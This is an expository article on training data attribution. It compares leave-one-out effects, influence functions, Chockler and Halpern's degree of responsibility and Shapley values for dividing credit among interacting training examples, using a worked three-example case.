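# Dividing responsibility for a model's behavior among training examples that interact

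## How training examples act together

Training data attribution studies how much each piece of a model's training data contributes to the model's behavior. Researchers and engineers use it to find mislabeled data, choose training data, explain puzzling answers and, in some proposals, decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. Dividing responsibility among examples is difficult because a model learns from all of them together. If fifty web pages state the same fact, the model would still learn it if any one page were removed. If a question takes two facts to answer, removing either from the training data is as harmful as removing both. Giving each example a single score therefore requires a rule for dividing responsibility, and rules that seem sensible give different results.

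A common shortcut is to score a group of examples by adding up the scores of its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, object that this treats the members as contributing independently, which they rarely do. People who select training data this way often end up with many near-repeats, because the examples with the highest individual scores tend to resemble one another.

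### The outcome function

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines the problem with three ingredients: a fixed training set, a learning algorithm and a score for the trained model. In its example, the training set holds the medical histories and diagnoses of 1,000 patients, the algorithm trains a small neural network to predict heart disease, and the score is the network's accuracy on other patients. For any subset S of the training set, v(S) is the score of a model trained from scratch on S alone. The function v is the outcome function.

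A training set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one. Three examples have eight subsets, and 24 have almost 17 million. For real datasets, researchers can only sample the outcome function, although Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, trained a model on all 256 subsets of a dataset split into eight parts. The units don't have to be single examples. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on attribution to single tokens, groups of examples and whole domains of text. The formulas stay the same, with "example" standing for any unit that can be included or left out.

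The score may be general accuracy or something narrower, such as the loss on one query or the probability of one answer. *Local Shapley* (2026) defines a separate outcome function for each test point and adds the resulting values to cover a whole test set. The choice of score can change an example's value a good deal. Ghorbani and Zou note that a patient's record could be worth more for predicting whether heart disease occurs than for predicting the age at which it starts. An example can also be irrelevant to average accuracy but decisive for one odd behavior. An example's responsibility is therefore defined only for a given outcome, learning procedure and set of other data.

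The procedure has to stay the same across subsets, or else v would mix the effect of the data with the effect of changed settings. There is more than one way to keep it the same. In their main experiments, Heidari and colleagues held the number of training steps and the batch size constant, so each piece of data was repeated fewer times as more pieces were added. A harmless addition can then lower the outcome slightly just because the other pieces are repeated less often. Fixing the number of passes over the data instead would give a somewhat different v.

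Two models trained on the same subset can also behave differently, because the initial weights and the order of the batches differ randomly between runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the result of one run as an expected outcome for the subset plus noise, and take the expected outcome as the quantity to explain. v(S) can likewise be read as the average result over many retrainings on S. The number of retrainings needed varies widely. Vary and colleagues compared the variance between reruns on the same subset with the variance of the expected outcome across subsets. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the noise variance was 3.43 times the variance due to the data. The ratio was 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for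 GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. So on CIFAR-10, a difference between single runs on two subsets is due more to noise than to the data, and averaging five runs per subset still leaves a ratio of about 0.69.

However, an example can matter without moving the average much. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe a toy regression problem in which removing one training point shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models far more scattered. The average also summarizes many possible models, whereas the model in use is just one of them. For questions about that one model, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) propose in *MAGIC* to hold the randomness in training fixed so that outcomes vary only with the data.

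### Redundant and complementary examples

The marginal contribution of example i to a subset S that lacks it is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in the outcome from adding i. If this change were the same for every S, Heidari and colleagues prove that a wide family of rules would give i that constant as its score. Choosing a score is harder when the change depends on which other examples are in S.

To see how a second example j alters the contribution of i, take the second difference:

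v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)

Here v(S, i) means the outcome on S with i added. Regrouping the terms gives the marginal contribution of i when j is present minus its marginal contribution when j is absent. Swapping i and j leaves the expression unchanged, so the relation is mutual. If the value is negative, each example contributes less when the other is present, and the two are redundant. If it is positive, each contributes more, and they are complementary. If it is zero, neither affects what the other adds to S.

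These names fit examples that raise the outcome, but they can mislead for examples that lower it. If either of two copies of a harmful document lowers v from 0 to −1, and adding the other lowers it no further, their second difference is +1 even though they are duplicates. The signs also flip if v is a loss, so it helps to define v so that a higher value means more of the behavior.

Near-duplicate documents, such as the same news story on two sites, are the everyday case of redundancy. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how near-duplicates change an example's influence. They took 1,000 question-and-answer records that occurred once and another 100 that occurred in five versions, one with the true answer and four with a single token of the answer swapped. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times,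 each time on a random half or so of the records, and compared the loss on each record between models trained with and without it. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on it by 1.410 on average. For a record with near-duplicates, the average reduction was 0.495, because a model trained without one version had usually been trained on others. Influence was spread across the versions, so the most influential training example for a record with near-duplicates had only 1.3 times the influence of the second most influential, compared with about nine times for a unique record, where the most influential example was normally the record itself.

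The pattern also appears in data that nobody has altered. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found about 38,000 examples with at least one near-duplicate in a corpus of 2.01 million. Among these, the more near-duplicates an example had, the less difference its own presence made. The correlation was moderate (−0.39), so much of the variation may come from other factors.

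Complementarity arises when a model has to combine facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned several language models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in, which requires both facts. The models did well on such questions when they wrote out their reasoning step by step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance if they had learned the two facts from separate documents, even though they recalled each fact perfectly. They could answer immediately if both facts appeared in the same document, or if one of them was a real fact from pretraining.

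So the same two documents would be complementary if v measures the answer after written reasoning, but would not interact if v measures the immediate answer, because neither document contributes to it. Newer models fall in between. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested large open models with reasoning switched off on questions that chain real facts, keeping only chains whose every link the model knew. The models correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-fact questions from memory, and all of them when the facts were in the prompt. For such a model, two facts would probably be strongly complementary on some questions and barely complementary on others.

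The same behavior can involve both redundant and complementary training data. Heidari and colleagues built a task in which a small transformer must carry out three additions in a row, for example from 2 to 6 to 13 to 16. Parts of the training data that teach the same addition are redundant. Parts that teach different additions are complementary, because the model needs all three to complete the task.

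### A case with three examples

Both interactions can occur among just three examples. Suppose examples 1 and 2 are copies of a document stating that Russ is married to Hay, and example 3 states that Hay was born in Showing. The behavior is naming Showing as the birthplace of Russ's spouse, with written reasoning allowed. It appears only if the training set includes example 3 and at least one of examples 1 and 2. The value v(S) is 1 if a model trained on S shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Real outcomes would fall between 0 and 1, but whole numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

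| Subset S | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The variables z₁, z₂ and z₃ mark inclusion: each is 1 if the example is in S and 0 if it is not. The product (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) equals 1 exactly when both copies are missing, so the condition for the behavior becomes

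v = z₃[1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)] = z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃

The terms z₁z₃ and z₂z₃ each represent the combined effect of one copy and example 3. On the full set both equal 1, so the last term subtracts the double count.

Any outcome function has a polynomial of this kind, and only one, as Heidari and colleagues show. The coefficient for a set A of examples is an alternating sum over the subsets B of A:

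c(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) v(B)

Here |A| is the number of examples in A. For a pair, the formula gives v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(empty), which is the second difference with nothing else in the training set. This equals +1 for the pair {1, 3} and for the pair {2, 3}.

Against an empty background, the second difference for examples 1 and 2, which are copies of one document, is 0 because neither has any effect without example 3. When example 3 is present, the second difference becomes 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The second difference for examples 1 and 3 also changes, from +1 when example 2 is absent to 0 when it is present, because example 3 can then have its effect without example 1. Both changes equal −1, the coefficient on z₁z₂z₃. Whether two examples are redundant or complementary therefore depends on which other examples are present, and a search that tested pairs only against an empty background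 would miss the duplicates here.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the model has trained on all three examples and names Showing. The question of how responsible example 1 is for this is still ambiguous, even though the table contains every fact about the outcomes.

Asking how responsible a training example is for a behavior may mean asking what would change if one trained the model again without that example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe training data attribution as typically a prediction problem of this sort. Anyone with enough computing power can check the answer, and it is the right question for someone deciding whether deleting a document would get rid of a behavior. The leave-one-out effect answers it for one example at a time.

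Asking how responsible an example is may mean asking what share of the total credit it should get. Ghorbani and Zou ask this kind of question when they consider how to compensate each patient for a medical record. The shares should add up to the whole effect, v(full set) − v(empty set). Retraining experiments can't determine how to split that effect. Splitting it requires a principle of fairness, and the Shapley value follows from one set of such principles.

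The question may instead be how far an example counts as a cause when others would have sufficed. In a standard case from law and philosophy, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing one fire would have changed nothing, yet few people would say that neither burned the house. The near-duplicates studied by Meeus and colleagues are a milder case. Each version made little difference by itself, but when the researchers prompted the models with the questions, the output scored about five times as high for these records as for unique ones (0.363 against 0.070) on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap with the true answers that runs from 0 to 1. Judging by the effect of a single record would have greatly underestimated how much the models had memorized these answers. The Banzhaf value and other weighted averages also count what an example adds when its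 substitutes are missing, so they can give it some credit here. Whether that credit measures causation is open to dispute.

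## Leave-one-out: the effect of removing one example

The most direct way to find out what an example contributed is to train the model again without it. Write N for the full training set and n for the number of examples in it. The leave-one-out effect of example i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

The leave-one-out effect of example i is its marginal contribution to the set of all the other examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* describes retraining without the removed data as the conceptual gold standard for attribution, and many methods that require less computation are designed to estimate its result.

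Courts make the same comparison in the "but for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea back at least to David Hume and thinks it may be the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are lawsuits over harm.

In the running example, removing example 1 leaves examples 2 and 3, which still produce the behavior, so the leave-one-out effect of example 1 is 1 − 1 = 0. The same holds for example 2. Removing example 3 leaves only the two copies, examples 1 and 2, and the behavior disappears, so its effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The scores are (0, 0, 1).

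All three scores exactly predict the effect of deleting one document, but they are less satisfactory as a division of responsibility. The model's output depends on Russ's marriage just as much as on Hay's birthplace, yet the documents that state whom Russ married get no credit.

### Redundant and jointly necessary examples

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than enough causes, like the house burned by two fires. The but-for test can miss all of those causes. Deleting both Examples 1 and 2 destroys the behavior, but each scores 0, so someone relying on the scores could wrongly conclude that both are safe to delete.

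The problem can easily arise when people debug a model. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) describes a programmer whose image classifier mistakes a small car for an animal because a faulty script labeled all five cars in the training set as animals. Correcting any one label makes no difference, so a programmer who tested the labels one at a time would conclude that none of them was at fault.

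Letting v take values between 0 and 1 reduces the error but does not remove it. Any one source of a fact appears less responsible when the training data establish that fact better. Suppose that each copy of a document halves the remaining chance that the model gets an answer wrong, so that m copies give v = 1 − (1/2)^m. A single copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0.5. With five copies, each has an effect of about 0.03, and the five effects sum to about 0.16, although removing all five copies would lower v by about 0.97.

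Complementary examples produce the opposite error. If k examples are all necessary for a behavior, removing any one of them removes the whole behavior, so each gets the full effect and the scores sum to k times the total. In the running example without example 2, examples 1 and 3 would each score 1, although the total effect would also be 1. Each score would still be correct for a single deletion, but a company that paid its data suppliers by these scores would pay twice for one behavior, and ten times for an answer that needed ten facts.

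Both errors come from the same piece of algebra. Setting zᵢ to 0 in the polynomial for v deletes every term that contains zᵢ, so the leave-one-out effect of i is the sum of the coefficients c(A) over all sets A that contain i. Adding up the scores of all the examples therefore counts each coefficient once for every member of its set:

sum of leave-one-out effects = Σ |A| c(A)

The total effect, v(N) − v(empty), includes the coefficient of each non-empty set once. For two copies that are each sufficient, v = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, and the scores sum to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For k jointly necessary examples, v is a single product of k variables, and the scores sum to k. The running example has two pair terms and a triple term, so its scores sum to 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. This equals the total effect only because the credit missing from the copies offsets the excess credit for example 3.

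### The influence function

Measuring every leave-one-out effect requires retraining the model once per example, and more often if the results vary from run to run. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a shortcut into modern machine learning from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. The method calculates the effect of a tiny change in an example's training weight, then extrapolates to full removal.

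Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ℓⱼ(θ) for the loss on training example j. Training minimizes the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓⱼ(θ)

Let θ* be the parameters at the minimum and f(θ) the outcome of interest, so that v(N) = f(θ*).

The derivation begins by giving example i a small extra weight ε. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize R(θ) + ε ℓᵢ(θ). At ε = 0 these are the original parameters θ*. Each example has weight 1/n in the average R(θ), so setting ε = −1/n removes example i.

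The gradient, which is the vector of slopes with respect to the parameters, is zero at a minimum. So for every small ε,

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H θ′(0) + ∇ℓᵢ(θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of its second derivatives at θ*. Solving for θ′(0) shows how fast the trained parameters move as the weight of example i grows:

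θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

Removing the example is a step of −1/n in ε, so it shifts the parameters by approximately (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*). Multiplying this shift by the gradient of f gives the change in the outcome. The leave-one-out effect has the opposite sign, because it subtracts the outcome without the example from the outcome with it:

v(N) − v(N without i) ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ measures how strongly example i pulls on the parameters, and tends to be large for examples that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian measures how far the parameters move in response. Koh and Liang interpret it as the resistance of the other training points, so an example has more influence if it pulls in a direction in which the others hardly vary. The inverse Hessian also accounts for redundancy, because a second copy of an example adds curvature in the direction in which the first one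 pulls, so each copy moves the parameters less.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation can be. The training data are n numbers xⱼ, each with loss (θ − xⱼ)²/2. The trained parameter θ* is then the mean, H is 1 and the gradient for example i is θ* − xᵢ. The influence function predicts that removing xᵢ will shift the mean by (θ* − xᵢ)/n, while the true shift is (θ* − xᵢ)/(n − 1). The prediction is 1 percent too small with 100 numbers and a third too small with three.

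### When the estimate holds

The derivation requires that training has reached a minimum, that the losses have second derivatives, and that H is invertible. Koh and Liang ensure that H is invertible by assuming that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all three conditions, but neural networks generally don't. Engineers often stop training before it reaches a minimum, and the loss can be flat or curve downward in some directions, which leaves H without a usable inverse.

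The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian and so raises the curvature in every direction. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) follows the now common practice of also replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that has no negative curvature. It evaluates the formula at the final parameters whether or not training has converged. The result is then no longer strictly the derivative that the formula was meant to give. Other methods avoid assuming convergence by differentiating through the training steps.

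The estimate's accuracy in practice depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, then removed each of the 500 training images they estimated to be most influential in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss on a test image matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. However, they retrained the network from its existing parameters rather than from scratch, so the comparison was not with v as defined here. ICLR Blogposts' *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* calls the approximation for the network unsatisfactory, based on the same results. More recently, Wang and colleagues reported rank correlations with retraining of around 0.5 in many settings, often rising to 0.6 when they averaged the scores of several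 trained models.

The outcome must also be smooth. The 0-or-1 outcome in the running example has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an influence function would need a substitute such as the probability of the answer "Showing". Smoothing can also help when the loss has a sharp corner, as it does for a support vector machine, a type of classifier. Koh and Liang's estimates for one were far too large at first, but after they rounded off the corner, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

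Within these limits, influence functions can find responsible examples that would otherwise be hard to spot. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 records to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They deliberately dropped 20 children who were not readmitted, which left four children in the training data, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, chosen at random, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The three readmitted children pushed the model toward the error, and the fourth pushed it away. The three records overlapped, but there were few enough that each still had a clear effect. If there had been three thousand such records, the effect of each one would probably have been much harder to detect.

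The influence function estimates the effect of removing a group S as the sum of the estimates for its members. The derivation gives the extra weight ε to all the members at once, replacing ℓᵢ with the sum of ℓⱼ over the group. The gradient of this sum is the sum of the gradients, and every later step only multiplies by fixed quantities, so the estimates add. As *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out, this follows from stopping at the first derivative, and the true effects of retraining need not add. Second-order versions include terms for pairs of examples.

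In the one-parameter model, removing k of the n numbers shifts the mean by the sum of (θ* − xⱼ) over the removed numbers, divided by n − k. The influence function divides the same sum by n, so when half the data is removed, its estimate is half the true shift. Koh and Liang left open how to handle large changes, such as removing all of one hospital's patients from the training data.

### The degree of responsibility

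Exact retraining would not save the copies in the running example from a score of 0, because the trouble lies in the but-for test itself. Theorists of causation have proposed a repair. Under the definition that Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern developed, an event can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some change to the other circumstances. The degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern proposed in *Responsibility and Blame*, turns this into a number:

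degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the event decisive. These changes must not alter the outcome unless the event also changes. If nothing would make the event decisive, the degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Changing any one vote would not have changed the result. But if five voters had chosen the opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six votes for the winner is already decisive, so those voters have a degree of 1, and the five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

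For training data, the natural change is deletion. If either of two examples would be enough to produce the behavior, deleting one makes the other decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2. If both are necessary, each is already decisive and has a degree of 1. In the running example, deleting example 2 makes example 1 decisive, because {1, 3} produces the behavior and {3} does not. Likewise, deleting example 1 makes example 2 decisive. Example 3 is decisive from the start, so the degrees are (1/2, 1/2, 1).

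| Case | But-for scores | Degrees of responsibility | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 election | 0 for each voter | 1/6 for each voter | 11/6 |
| 6–5 election | 1 for each winning voter | 1 for each winning voter | 6 |
| Either of two examples suffices | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Two examples, both necessary | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Running example | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 2 |

The total effect is 1 in every row, so the degrees are not shares of it. The repair corrects the scores of redundant examples but does not change those of jointly necessary ones. When the outcome is 0 or 1 and extra data never lowers it, the sum of the degrees can exceed the total effect but never fall below it. To see why it cannot fall below, suppose the smallest group whose removal would end the behavior has t members. Each member becomes decisive once the other t − 1 are removed, so each has a degree of at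 least 1/t, and their degrees sum to at least 1.

Whether a sum above the total is a fault depends on what the scores are used for. Chockler and Halpern note that in American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at Ned's $100 bottle and break it, and Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy. But when a fixed budget is divided among data suppliers, their payments can't add up to more than the budget.

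The scores also depend on which changes one allows. In the 11–0 election, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6 if voters can switch their votes. If the only change allowed is staying home, ten others would have to do so before the last vote was decisive, and each voter's degree would be 1/11. With training data, switching an example's label can likewise give a different score from deleting the example.

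The need for a yes-or-no outcome causes more trouble, because the degree of responsibility depends on the threshold even when the model and the data stay the same. In the example of five copies that each halve the chance of error, counting the behavior as present when v is at least 0.5 gives each copy a degree of 1/5, since four must be removed before the fifth is decisive. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the degree 1/2. At 0.95 every copy is decisive, so each has a degree of 1.

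Chockler and Halpern had doubts too, and suggested that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election gets the same degree, 1, as each winning voter in a 100–99 election, though responsibility seems more diffuse in the larger election. Halpern later called the definition naive and considered variants, including one that replaces 1/(k + 1) with 1/2ᵏ and one that counts how many different changes would make an event decisive. He cites some evidence that people take the number of such changes into account when they judge responsibility.

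An outcome function also leaves out some facts that matter to causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle with equally good aim, but Suzy's gets there first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Most people would say that Suzy broke it. A causal model that includes only who threw can't distinguish the two, so Chockler and Halpern add variables for whose rock hit. The outcome function v(S) likewise depends only on which examples were in the training set. If a model learned about Russ's marriage from example 1 and was trained on example 2 much later, when there was nothing left to learn from it, v would still treat the copies identically.

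### Blame, and attempts to use the measure on training data

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from the degree of blame, which depends on what someone knew before acting. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, while each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

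The same distinction applies to people who supply data. Suppose someone contributes example 1, knows that example 3 is in the training set, and thinks there is an even chance that example 2, the other copy, is too. Their degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if example 2 is there and 1 if it isn't, so their degree of blame is the average, 3/4. In the running example, their actual degree of responsibility is 1/2, whatever they believed.

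No published work appears to have scored training examples by Chockler and Halpern's measure. Researchers have applied it to the inputs of trained models, as in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) and *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026). The closest parallel is in databases, where *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a row a responsibility of 1/2 for a query's answer if the row becomes decisive once one other row is removed. The calculation is the same for examples 1 and 2, but rerunning a query usually takes far less computation than retraining a model.

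*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the name differently. It defines the "causal responsibility" of a group of training examples as the fraction by which a model's bias falls when one retrains without the group, which is a leave-one-out effect for groups. In the running example, with v in place of bias, the two copies would get 1 as a pair and 0 separately. Testing the right group therefore reveals the redundancy, but doesn't divide the credit within the group.

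The amount of computation required is probably the main reason nobody has gone further. Computing the degree of responsibility is NP-hard even when every variable has just two values, so an exact method would probably need a search that grows exponentially with the number of examples. With training data, each step of that search would require retraining the model. Checking whether one example among 10,000 becomes decisive after two deletions could involve about 50 million pairs. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that formal definitions of this kind suit small problems whose outcomes can be listed, and would be hard to apply to the training of deep networks. They instead ask the but-for question about whole stages of training, such as pretraining or fine-tuning.

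Chakarov and colleagues also rejected the definition of causation behind the measure, because it would be intractable to compute and because it only sorts events into causes and non-causes. The degree of responsibility fixes the second problem but not the first. Their own score for a training example measures how often changing its label would change the mistaken prediction, across many alternative labelings of the other examples. Each of the five mislabeled cars can get credit, because in some of these labelings enough of the other cars are already labeled correctly that correcting one more changes the prediction. When they corrected labels from the highest score down, accuracy on held-out data kept improving until they reached scores below 0.28.

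## The Shapley value and the core: dividing the whole effect

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, v(N) − v(empty), so they work as shares of it, whereas leave-one-out effects and degrees of responsibility rarely add up to that total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the idea to training data, with the examples as the players. Jia, Dao and colleagues did the same that year in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. They were working with a large US hospital to build a market in which patients would submit parts of their medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them, and they needed a way to split each payment among the patients.

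### Averaging over orders

Imagine adding the examples to an empty training set one at a time, and crediting each with the change in v when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ, i) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the set of examples that come before i in a given order, and the sum runs over all the orders, of which there are six in the running example.

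| Order | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Example 1 gets credit only when it arrives after example 3 and before its own copy, which happens in one of the six orders. The credits in every row add up to 1 because each step starts from the outcome of the previous step, so the averages also add up to 1.

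Many orders give the same marginal contribution, since it depends on which examples came before i and not on their sequence. If the set S comes first, there are |S|! ways to arrange its members and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the examples that follow i. Grouping the orders in this way gives the subset formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] [v(S, i) − v(S)]

The sum now runs over all subsets S that don't contain i. With three examples, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single example and 1/3 for the pair. Example 3 raises the outcome from 0 to 1 when it joins {1}, {2} or {1, 2}, so it scores 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. In general, each subset size has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the subsets of that size. The largest subset, which alone determines the leave-one-out effect, has only 1/n of the weight.

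If either of two copies is enough for a behavior, whichever is added first gets the credit, and each scores 1/2. With five copies that each halve the chance of error, each copy scores about 0.19, a fifth of the total effect, compared with a leave-one-out effect of about 0.03. If two examples are both necessary, whichever is added second gets the credit, and again each scores 1/2. The Shapley value avoids both errors that leave-one-out makes. But it gives the two pairs the same scores, so the scores alone don't show whether deleting one example would do nothing or remove the behavior entirely.

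### Four axioms and one rule

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, known as axioms. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, state them in the standard form:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total effect.
- **Symmetry:** if two examples would add the same amount to every subset that contains neither, they have the same score.
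- **Null player:** an example that never changes the outcome scores 0.
- **Linearity:** if an outcome function is the sum of two others, each example's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

The proof that only one rule is possible uses the polynomial form of v. Each term of the polynomial is a simple outcome function in its own right. It equals c(A) when the training set includes all of A, and 0 otherwise. For this function, every example outside A is a null player and scores 0. The examples in A are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all have the same score. By efficiency their scores add up to c(A), so each is c(A)/|A|. The constant term, v(empty), goes to nobody, because no example changes it. Linearity then puts the terms back together:

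φᵢ = Σ c(A)/|A|, over all sets A that contain i

Any rule that satisfies the axioms must give these scores. The average over orders satisfies them because its credits add up to the total, it counts all orders equally, and it averages differences in v, which are 0 for a null player and add when outcome functions add. It is therefore the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

In the running example, v = z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃. The first term adds 1/2 each to examples 1 and 3, the second adds 1/2 each to examples 2 and 3, and the last subtracts 1/3 from each of the three. Example 1 gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and example 3 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. The leave-one-out effect sums the same coefficients without dividing them by |A|.

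Some papers on data valuation state the theorem incorrectly. Ghorbani and Zou leave out efficiency and claim that the other three axioms determine the scores up to a constant factor, and *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) makes the same omission. Leave-one-out is a counterexample, since it satisfies symmetry, null player and linearity, but its scores in the running example, (0, 0, 1), are not a multiple of the Shapley values, (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Without efficiency, the members of a set A must still receive equal shares of its term, but the axioms don't determine how large those shares are. Many other rules therefore satisfy the three axioms, including the semivalues, which average marginal contributions with different weights on the subset sizes.

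### Whether the axioms suit training data

Efficiency is easiest to defend when the scores are payments. Jia and colleagues argue that a rational group would expect to distribute everything it earned together. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) considers efficiency much more relevant to federated learning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data, than to scoring individual examples in one central dataset. Clients, unlike examples, may expect rewards that fit within a budget.

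If the scores serve only to rank examples, they don't have to add up to the model's accuracy, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) accordingly lists efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to the whole effect, as a desirable property, separate from the axioms it associates with fairness. Ghorbani and Zou used the scores only for ranking when they looked for wrong labels in three datasets. They inspected the examples with the lowest Shapley values first and found the wrong labels early. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with a logistic regression but little better than random inspection with the other two models.

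Rescaling can't always restore efficiency. If two copies of an example are each sufficient for the behavior, removing either one changes nothing, so their leave-one-out effects add up to 0 and no rescaling can make them add up to the whole effect of 1. Another objection is that efficiency assigns the whole effect to the data, although people also cleaned the data and designed the training procedure. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) addresses this by counting derived data and data-related services as contributors too, so that they can receive part of the total.

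The case for symmetry is that an example's score should depend on its effect on the outcome, not on who supplied it. But an original and its copy have the same effect, so if example 2 in the running example was copied from example 1, each still scores 1/6. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) relaxes symmetry so that scores can reflect dependencies like this one. *Rethinking Data Value* groups contributors by documented dependencies and requires symmetry only within a group. Suppose examples 1 and 3 form the first group and the copy comes after them. Only the orders 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 remain, and the scores become (1/2, 0, 1/2).

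That seems fairer to the person who wrote the original. But it requires a reliable record of who copied whom, which the outcome function can't supply. If two reporters had established Russ's marriage independently, there would be no reason to put one of them first.

The null-player axiom is hard to dispute, since an example that makes no difference to any subset has contributed nothing to the outcome. But it seldom applies to real data, because random differences between training runs give almost every example some measured effect. The copies in the running example are not null players, even though removing either one from the full set changes nothing, because adding either one to {3} changes the outcome. An example with a score of 0 is not necessarily a null player either, since positive and negative contributions can cancel out. The scores are also usually estimates, and *A case for data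 valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) cites earlier findings that estimated Shapley values need not have the fairness properties of exact ones.

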